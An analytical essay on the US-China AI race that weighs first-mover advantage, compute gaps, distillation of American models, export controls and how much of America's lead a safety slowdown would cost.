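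Pax Silica had 24 members by June 2026, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The EU joined on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The same week, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration committing them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The US has made the hesitation argument part of its foreign policy by asking countries that don't build frontier models to agree that strict rules are the wrong approach to those models.

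On 15 November 2026, days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the Emirates, but not the EU. They all promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

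It is unclear what the partners get in return. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) describes shared principles and five proposed working groups, including one on adopting AI in important industries, but working groups don't guarantee partners any chips. Some Indian commentators hope for more. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that they see Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. If they are right, India would be better off joining, though a member with few chokepoints of its own would still depend on the others.

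Europe has one of the best chokepoints in the world because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Without those machines, Nvidia's designs and frontier models would be of little use. Yet the EU has no coherent industrial policy for semiconductors, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that this weakens its bargaining position. The United Arab Emirates has no comparable technology, but it bargained as one country and got the chips it wanted.

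## Does getting there first bring a lasting advantage?

The American government restricts chip sales and recruits countries into Pax Silica to keep its lead in AI. The argument that hesitation loses the race depends most on the premise that the leader can use a short head start to dominate everybody else. In that case, a country could lose its independence by being cautious for a few months. But if rivals soon catch up anyway, and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, a country that slows down loses some sales and prestige.

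### The case for a lasting lead

Anthropic's *2028* argues that a country with far more compute should pull further ahead, provided that it stops its rivals from smuggling chips, renting them abroad or distilling its models. The paper reasons that a company with more compute can run more experiments, so it finds more of the methods that get better results from each chip. The company's models then do a growing share of the research, which speeds it up further.

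In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China doesn't match that year's advances until 2029 or 2030. The lead also attracts allies, customers and researchers, who add to it. In the other scenario, the United States still develops the technology first, but Chinese companies follow within a few months, China adopts AI faster, and the democracies gain no security from having been first. Anthropic therefore thinks a government can make a lead last by protecting it, but that being first is not enough.

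Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond human level. He expects the resulting military advantage to overcome even nuclear deterrents. That would be a decisive strategic advantage, the strong form of the claim that getting there first brings a lasting lead.

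To see why the speed of progress matters so much, suppose that the ability of AI systems doubles at regular intervals and that a follower is always six months behind the leader.

| Time in which ability doubles | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The lead is six months in every row, but much more happens in those six months when progress is fast. If the leader then runs out of chips or ideas and stops improving, the follower catches up six months later, so the leader has to use its advantage before then.

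There is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this overstates the productivity gain. In one regular test, a model must make a small training program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In September Amodei wrote that help from AI was the main reason for drastically faster progress since about the summer.

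Helping with research is still different from running it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for systems that do most of the work of inventing, testing and installing successive improvements with little human direction. In April 2026 Anthropic set a group of AI agents to work on an open problem in AI safety. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. As late as November, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argued in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that researchers lacked clear frameworks for thinking about where self-improvement would lead.

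Anthropic also mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how fast the whole job can go. If AI did nine-tenths of the research instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. Anthropic has already seen something like this, as engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. If AI took over the last tenth as well, the supply of compute would determine the speed of research.

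### From a better model to dominance

Even a huge lead in AI models would not by itself give a country military dominance. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that if China led in AI, it could dominate democracies militarily, "for example with AI-driven drones". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls this an incomplete "link chain", a term from competitive debating. A country would also have to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the finished drones to the war.

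The full chain has at least seven steps, and supporters have argued for some of them much better than others.

| Step | How supporters defend it |
|---|---|
| More compute produces better models | They argue it from more than a decade of results |
| Better models speed up work on their successors | They argue it with data from inside AI companies |
| The speedup is large enough to widen the lead | They forecast it from current trends |
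| Rivals cannot copy or steal the results | Anthropic argues that governments can stop smuggling and distillation, but says little about theft of the models |
| Better models soon become better weapons and richer industries | They mostly assert it |
| The advantage overcomes a rival's armed forces, including nuclear weapons | Aschenbrenner asserts it, while Anthropic claims only that a large lead would deter aggression |
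| The leader controls its AI and acts before the rival catches up | They mostly assume it |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the claim that the leader could overcome a rival's forces. A country with very advanced AI might well defeat one that had only today's systems, but not necessarily one whose AI was slightly worse. If military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, a small advantage in software may not help much. The leader would then need a very large lead, which is hard to get while foreign governments can steal models. They cite research concluding that current security cannot prevent such theft.

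Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as an obedient weapon once China has it. This criticism is a little unfair, because Amodei says that Chinese developers would run the same risks of losing control and considers what happens if they avoid them. But the point applies to every country, since a government that gets superhuman AI first gains no advantage if it can't control it.

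### Ding's answer: spread matters more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has the best-developed alternative to the idea that the first country wins. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries rose by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies, whereas older theories emphasised dominance in the newest industries. In Ding's theory, a country most needs a broad base of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry, and the benefits take decades to arrive.

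The Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, illustrates the theory. Germany had many of the best chemists, and its companies dominated synthetic dyes, the most scientific industry of the time. The United States still came out ahead, which suggests that leading the newest industries did not decide a country's rank. Ding attributes the American lead to the spread of machine tools, which cut metal parts to exact sizes. Workers could assemble identical parts without filing each one to fit, and the method spread from gun factories to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Americans even made wide use of basic chemical processes, though many of the famous discoveries were German.

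*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews and a reply from Ding. The critics accept much of this history but question what it proves. David Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States in the 1990s mainly because it had far fewer people, whereas Ding blames the slow spread of computers through the Japanese economy. Ding replies that the Japanese challenge was real, since Japan's output reached 71 per cent of America's, while China's is now around 65 per cent. A few cases can't settle this question. America in 1900 also had more people and land than Germany, although size explains less about productivity, which is what Ding mainly wants to explain.

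Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is much better at explaining the past than at helping a government predict which technology will matter next. The most important question for AI comes from Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who ask whether it might drive its own spread by replacing workers. An AI agent can do some of the work needed to adopt it, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas a machine like the lathe could not train the mechanics who used it.

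About two weeks after Anthropic published its paper, Ding criticised it in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. Anthropic had written that a government could deploy a new AI capability, such as swarm coordination, "in weeks, not years". Ding points out that the paper's source for this was a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes even ten years to affect national power, a delay of a few months now makes little difference.

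Ding also rejects Anthropic's fear that China would adopt AI faster if its models were nearly as good as American ones. He points to China's low use of cloud computing and to his research finding that the Chinese military shares technology and staff with civilian industry much less efficiently than the American military does. If he is right, the United States could lose much of its lead in models and still get more out of AI than China does.

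Ding's essay is weakest on recursive self-improvement. He grants that it might make AI different from earlier technologies, then answers with one example, a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to reorganise their work around supervising agents. Larger organisations would probably find this harder. But Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code before February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. AI spreads most easily in an AI company, but 15 months is still much less than the decades electricity took to spread.

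### What happened to companies that came first

Early studies of first movers found that pioneers held about 30 per cent of their markets. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that these figures were too high, because the databases left out pioneers that had failed and let successful companies describe themselves as pioneers. They used books and magazines written when each product was new to identify who had sold it first in 36 categories, from sewing machines to video games. They then compared these pioneers with early leaders, the companies with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

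| | First to sell | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | More than half |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. MITS, for example, sold the first personal computer in 1975, but IBM, which entered in 1981, led the market when Golder and Tellis did their study. The comparison favors the early leaders, because companies had to succeed to be counted among them, while the pioneers include those that failed. Even so, being first was a poor predictor of leading later. In the categories that began after the Second World War, pioneers typically led for only five years.

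Among companies that survive, an early start brings a lasting advantage. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* (Huff and Robinson, 1994) studied 34 kinds of everyday consumer goods and found that a longer head start brought a larger advantage in market share. Second entrants needed more than two decades to eliminate it.

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, whose 1988 article shaped much of this research, reviewed the evidence in a later handbook. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, say that claims of a first-mover advantage deserve suspicion unless somebody names the mechanism behind it. They accept four:

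- The pioneer keeps its technology to itself.
- It takes control of scarce resources before others can.
- Its customers find it expensive to switch.
- Its product becomes more useful as more people use it, as a telephone network does.

Followers have advantages too. In one study that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, imitators could copy patented inventions for about 65 per cent of the pioneer's cost, and they copied 60 per cent of them within four years. Another study found that the average time before a competitor entered a new market fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Pioneers tended to be more profitable for 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that.

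Control of scarce resources, in this case advanced chips, is the most promising of the four mechanisms for AI. Samsung is the closest business parallel to what Anthropic describes. It was repeatedly first with a new generation of memory chips, earned high profits before competitors arrived, and used those profits to be first with the next generation. But Lieberman and Montgomery also warn that rivals can easily overtake a pioneer when products improve quickly and customers mostly agree on what is better. Both conditions describe AI models fairly well.

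We can learn little about countries from the failure rates themselves. Many pioneers failed because they were small companies without the money to build a large business, which is not much of a problem for the United States. Great powers also seldom disappear the way bankrupt companies do. A state can do things that a company legally can't, such as cutting off a rival's supplies or bombing its factories. A follower in a market has years to win back customers, whereas a country that loses a war in its first week may never get a second chance. The business evidence is therefore useful for understanding how leads shrink in peaceful competition, but not for judging what a government could do with a lead while it lasted.

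### A contest without a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published on the national security website Lawfare, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) accept that an American lead is worth having but deny that it justifies every sacrifice. The Action Plan models the AI race on the race to the Moon, which ended with a landing, but AI has no such endpoint. Arbel and Tokson say that to win permanently, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. They argue that American officials who intend any of these should state this publicly.

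Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader's progress helps its competitors advance. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, which DeepSeek's R1 soon matched, but the release proved that a model could improve by reasoning for longer before it answered. Other companies then knew where to put their effort. Before o1, the American lead had depended largely on compute. The new approach made clever methods more important, which gave Chinese researchers a better chance of competing.

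Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the West has stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that ASML's machines use to print advanced chips. Both depend on enormous investment and on manufacturing skills that people learn only by doing the work. AI methods spread more easily, through published papers and researchers who change jobs. But the lead in lithography still matters for AI, because frontier AI runs on chips made with those machines.

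On recursive self-improvement, they argue that returns usually diminish, that chips and electricity will limit growth, and that competitors will soon catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. The last point doesn't follow, because a follower that starts the same process six months later stays six months behind for as long as the process continues. On the fastest assumption in the table above, the leader would be 64 times as capable throughout. The point about limits is much stronger, because a shortage of chips or power would slow the leader and give the follower time to close the gap.

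Alvin Graylin, who has worked in technology in the United States and China for 35 years, thinks Washington is preparing for the wrong contest. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he distinguishes four kinds of race: a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race, an innovation race with many winners, and a platform race for the most users. He thinks the United States has concentrated on the simple race and the arms race, while China increasingly competes in the innovation and platform races, where he expects more of the long-term value to be.

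According to Graylin, belief in a decisive advantage rests on three assumptions: that there is a finish line, that denying China chips will preserve the American lead, and that the winner takes everything. He disputes the last by citing Cursor, a coding tool whose users' favourite model changed almost every month in 2025. This shows that no company dominates, but it is weaker evidence about countries, because American companies could keep overtaking one another while America stayed ahead.

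The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, and the United States never used it to prevent the Soviets from building a bomb. People who expect AI to give the leader a decisive advantage can answer that America had few bombs in those years and that AI would be useful for far more than destruction. But a country that won't attack a peaceful rival may have no way to make a temporary military lead permanent.

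The American armed forces are also slow to get new models. Graylin says approval for use with secret information can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that planners of the 2026 operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. If American soldiers get a model a year late, a lead of a few months over China is gone before they can use it. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models is meant to fix this.

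### When even a short lead pays

Cyberattacks are the best reason to think a lead of a few months could matter even without an intelligence explosion. In its first weeks of use, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in important software, faster than people could fix them. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. An attacker who gets in can leave hidden ways to return, so the damage may continue after the lead is gone.

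The American government seems to see the attraction. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to help with offensive operations.

Graylin replies that cyber advantages fade very quickly. He cites tests in which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did as well at hacking as Mythos Preview. Ding adds that many systems at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, turned out to be fairly well protected, and he doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Both points reduce the value of a short lead but don't eliminate it, because a defender that gets the model first can fix its own systems before anybody attacks them. Even a few weeks' lead is a real advantage for that defender, though it falls far short of dominance.

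Drones are different because they need factories. According to Graylin, China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, so it might turn a lead in models into large numbers of weapons faster than the United States could. Ding's research on the Chinese military is a reason to doubt this, but if it is true, a Chinese lead could be dangerous to America even if an American lead of the same length would not let America dominate China. The fear of falling behind is therefore easier to defend than the hope that a lead would bring dominance.

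### The conditions for a decisive lead

A lead of a few months could be decisive only if AI improved itself very quickly, rivals could not steal or imitate the results, and the leader could overcome the shortages of chips, electricity, factories and trained people that keep better software from becoming national power. Today AI speeds up research, but people still choose most of the goals. Secrets leak within months, and building a factory or a power plant takes years.

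The conditions also conflict. A company that sells its best model earns money for more chips but exposes the model to distillation. Keeping the model secret protects the company's methods, but it gives up some of the income and the rest of the economy has to wait for the benefits. Haste also makes secrets harder to protect, since security takes time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries that develop AI without restraints give their adversaries new weaknesses to exploit.

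A more modest advantage is much easier to gain. Export controls can keep chips scarce for a rival for years, and early access to a model helps defenders even if everyone has it by the end of the year. How much caution hurts a country's position depends on what it delays. A month spent protecting a model from theft may lengthen the country's lead, because a rival that steals the model can close a gap of months in a day.

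## How much of the American lead would a slowdown cost?

An American slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers too, because they learn a lot from American models. The more it slowed them, the less of their lead American companies would lose. People who warn against slowing down usually assume that Chinese companies would keep their present speed, in which case every month of progress the Americans gave up would take a month off their lead.

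### What it means to be seven months behind

Researchers measure the American lead by counting the months since the best American model was last at the level of today's best Chinese model. The blogger scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A government deciding whether to slow down would rather know the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will take to match today's best American model. The forward-looking gap has to be forecast, and it equals the backward-looking gap only if China advances as fast as America did.

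Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score for each model and calculates the gap between American and Chinese models for every day. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024, which produced the 14-month gap. Companies release models only every few weeks or months, so the gap changes in jumps, and a figure for a single day can be misleading.

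Some estimates are lower. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Mozilla put that gap at 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Both figures compare open models with closed ones, but nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

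The lower figures also cover a later period, when Chinese companies were catching up. The British government's AI Security Institute put the gap at 4–7 months in 2026, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*. The American lead then widened again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late autumn Anthropic's best public model scored 65 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

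Estimates of the lead also depend on which tests are used. A US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, although the model was cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Gaps given as percentages are harder to interpret, because a few per cent could take a week or a year to make up, and because scores bunch together on any test that the best models have nearly mastered. Stanford researchers found a performance gap of only 2.7 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and Bloomberg Intelligence found 6 per cent in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

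Public tests leave out models that companies have built but not released. In December 2026 an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, added two months to the estimated American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, has also said that unreleased American models may mean the gap is widening, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Trump has put the lead at "at least a year", which is high but not absurd, since Epoch AI's estimate of seven months plus ChinaTalk's two makes nine.

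### What sixteen times the compute is worth

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates how far behind China would be if it could not distill American models. According to ChinaTalk's explanation of the estimate, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how models have improved with compute, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation lets the Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months, and the remaining gap roughly matches what others measure.

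A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, each adds 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Halving American compute would therefore shorten the American lead by a little over three months. Distillation is equivalent to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

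How much of the lead would survive a bigger cut depends on whether distillation always recovers 6.5 months or always recovers half the gap.

| American compute kept | Ratio to Chinese compute | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
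| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The last column is more plausible when the lead is small, because nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet. A government could get to the second row without switching anything off. If compute was set to double in both countries within a year and America froze its own, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8.

All of this depends on the ratio being right. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States about 74 per cent of global capacity and China 14 per cent, a ratio of about five. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would produce a lead of just under eight months, leaving almost nothing for distillation to explain. IFP's ratio is probably the better guide, because individual companies train the models. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu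 and its rival MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

China could narrow the compute gap between its leading AI developer and OpenAI by pooling its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that OpenAI has 5 to 10 per cent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In its scenario, the Chinese government gathers 10 per cent into a single national project, at least matching OpenAI's share. At present, rival Chinese companies divide the country's compute among themselves.

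A doubling may also be worth more than 3.25 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes that ten times the compute is worth one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the top of that range, halving American compute would erase the whole measured lead. At that rate, however, having 16 times the compute should have put America about 29 months ahead, so China must be making up some 22 months in other ways. If most of those months come from copying, an American slowdown would also slow China a great deal.

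The 6.5-month figure for distillation rests on thin evidence, including experiments by DeepSeek. In one, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own best model, according to *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an *Economist* article reprinted by Hindustan Times. This shows that a small model can learn cheaply from a much stronger one, but it is weaker evidence about models near the frontier. The same article quotes Saif Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan has also written for IFP, so his estimate is not an independent check.

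### How much China drafts

Chinese companies have tried to copy American models on a large scale. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Anthropic had traced over 16 million exchanges with its models, made through more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among those responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation.

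Distillation is not illegal, though American companies' terms of service forbid using it to build a competitor. Chinese officials told American officials in July that it is a standard technique, and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The article also reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

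Distillation is attractive because it saves compute. American companies now spend over half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model attempts a hard problem many times and learns from the attempts that work. A Chinese company can skip most of the failures by training on the American models' finished answers. ChinaTalk estimates that drafting as a whole, which includes cheaper data as well as distillation, is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

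Others think distillation matters less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, grants that it gives a model a useful start in learning to reason but thinks it is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that most distillation is fairly harmless work, such as cleaning up existing data, and concludes that the campaigns Anthropic first reported probably had very mixed effects.

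Beren's view implies that Chinese companies make up for their lack of chips in some other way, usually said to be ingenuity. DeepSeek has invented methods that get more out of each chip. But American laboratories adopt those methods too, and they can run far more experiments of their own, so ChinaTalk sees little reason to expect Chinese companies to find better methods faster. This seems right, and a gap of only seven months is therefore hard to explain unless Chinese companies benefit a good deal from following the American leaders.

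Some people in China themselves worry about the habit of distilling other companies' models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI researchers from doing it. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly ever let ByteDance get ahead.

### When the leader slows down

*The Economist* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Suppose, for example, that American companies start seven months ahead and work at half speed for a year. They would make as much progress as they now make in six months.

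| Chinese speed that year | Chinese progress | American lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months' worth | 1 month |
| Down by a quarter | 9 months' worth | 4 months |
| Down by half | 6 months' worth | 7 months |

Amodei assumes the first row when he warns that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The second row follows if drafting always closes half of the gap that would otherwise exist. A follower is then always halfway between the leader and the point it would have reached alone, so it slows by half as much as the leader does. Chinese companies would then catch up only after the Americans had given up 13 or 14 months of progress, about twice the measured lead. The third row would require Chinese companies to be unable to make progress on their own, which few people believe.

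The slowdown in China would also come later, because its companies would still have months' worth of American models to learn from when the Americans slowed down.

ChinaTalk examines two ways the United States might act alone. In the first, the government caps companies' compute or restricts their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times more compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect.

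That conclusion is more convincing for compute than for automated research. IFP's conversion of compute into months is based on a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI now causes much of the acceleration, a country that gave up automated research would lose gains that compound, while a Chinese company with a slightly weaker model could continue automating its own research. The company would still be short of chips for its experiments, but nobody knows how much that would slow it down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose limiting the damage by acting only after automated research passes a danger threshold, and then shifting resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading existing AI.

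In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. If they add six months of testing, Chinese companies must wait six months longer to learn from each new model. Assuming this drafting closes half the gap, China would fall from 6.5 to about 9.5 months behind the best American models. America would still appear to be losing ground, because China would be only 3.5 months behind the best models that anyone could buy.

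Delaying the release of new models would reduce the income American companies use to pay for chips, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of the lost income would go to Chinese competitors. Hospitals and banks would wait longer for better software. The delay would also do little to prevent accidents before release, since the companies would keep building and using more capable models internally.

### Chips, copying and theft

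China's supply of chips could affect America's lead more than any American safety rule. The Hindustan Times article *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an IFP estimate that rented overseas data centres provide nearly a quarter of Chinese AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it to rented servers over the internet could have taken months.

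A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires certain overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. Those already doing so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

At 3.25 months per doubling, losing all the rented compute would put China about 1.4 months further behind, and losing the smuggled chips as well would increase that to about 2.8 months. People inside Chinese AI companies expect longer delays. The Business Times reports that Moonshot fears the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, while Zhipu's next flagship model may slip into 2027.

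Both could be right, because the loss affects some Chinese companies more than others. Moonshot rents most of its compute abroad, whereas Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. The American lead depends on how well China's best company does, so if one of those three kept pace, Moonshot's troubles would hardly affect the lead.

ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* also argues that export controls burden a whole industry more than any single training run. A company that is short of chips can still gather enough to train one good model, but then struggle to run it for millions of customers. That would explain why competitive Chinese models kept appearing under the controls. Enforcement matters too. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to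 80,000 Hours. But middlemen may find new places to rent from, and a large number of Nvidia's H200 chips are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong.

Huawei's chips are China's main hope of doing without Nvidia, but the company's greatest shortage is of fast memory. Only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, and the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. CXMT, the Chinese company trying to fill the gap, can use only a fifth of the advanced memory it makes. Developers also face buggy, poorly documented software for Chinese chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

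In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Two sites can't establish the ratio between the countries' total capacity, but the comparison shows how much more compute an American company can put in one place. China has plenty of electricity, so more power stations would not close the gap.

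US chip controls may eventually speed up the change they are meant to prevent. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, in The Straits Times, suggests that Chinese companies that have to use Huawei's chips will help fix the chips' software, and that the move away from Nvidia may then be hard to reverse. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is the critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

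New barriers to distillation work faster than chip controls, because Chinese companies use answers from American models mostly to refine their own models between major releases. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be collecting it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its models refuse. It says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

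Cutting the data Chinese companies collect by 90 per cent need not cut the benefit by 90 per cent, because they still have what they collected earlier and can choose their remaining questions more carefully. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers who offer access to Claude through foreign addresses. Some of them also sell their customers' questions and the answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

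The barriers to copying are weakest for programming. A model that writes software has to show its user which files it edits and which tests it runs, so a competitor can record those actions even if the reasoning is hidden, and can run the code to check that it works. Chinese companies also seem to have copied programming more than any other skill. MiniMax, which concentrated on it, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic initially reported. Losing the lead in programming would matter because AI research is mostly software work.

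Theft of a model could make all these estimates wrong. Delaying release for longer would not prevent this, because a spy could copy an unreleased model. The thief would still need chips to run the model and skill to improve it, and the next American model might restore the lead.

### How wide the uncertainty is

By these estimates, halving American compute would shorten the country's lead by between 1.6 and 7 months. A year at half speed could shorten it by six months or by almost nothing, and a longer wait before release might increase the real lead. Losses at the upper end would leave the United States roughly level with China, and any further slowdown would put it behind.

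Better estimates may not settle the argument. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the anxiety persists because people keep finding other Chinese strengths to worry about, such as electricity and returning scientists. Many of these matter little at the frontier. For instance, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

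The most useful measurement would be how fast Chinese companies improve when they can't copy, because that determines which row of the half-speed table is right. The American crackdown on distillation is a rough test of this. If drafting matters as much as IFP thinks, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year, but by less in programming, where copying is still easy. The chip rule came only weeks after the crackdown, so the effects of the two will be hard to separate for companies like Moonshot. ByteDance is a better test because it has a stockpile of chips and a ban on distilling competitors' models. If its models stay within seven months of the best American ones anyway, Amodei's limit on pacing is about right.

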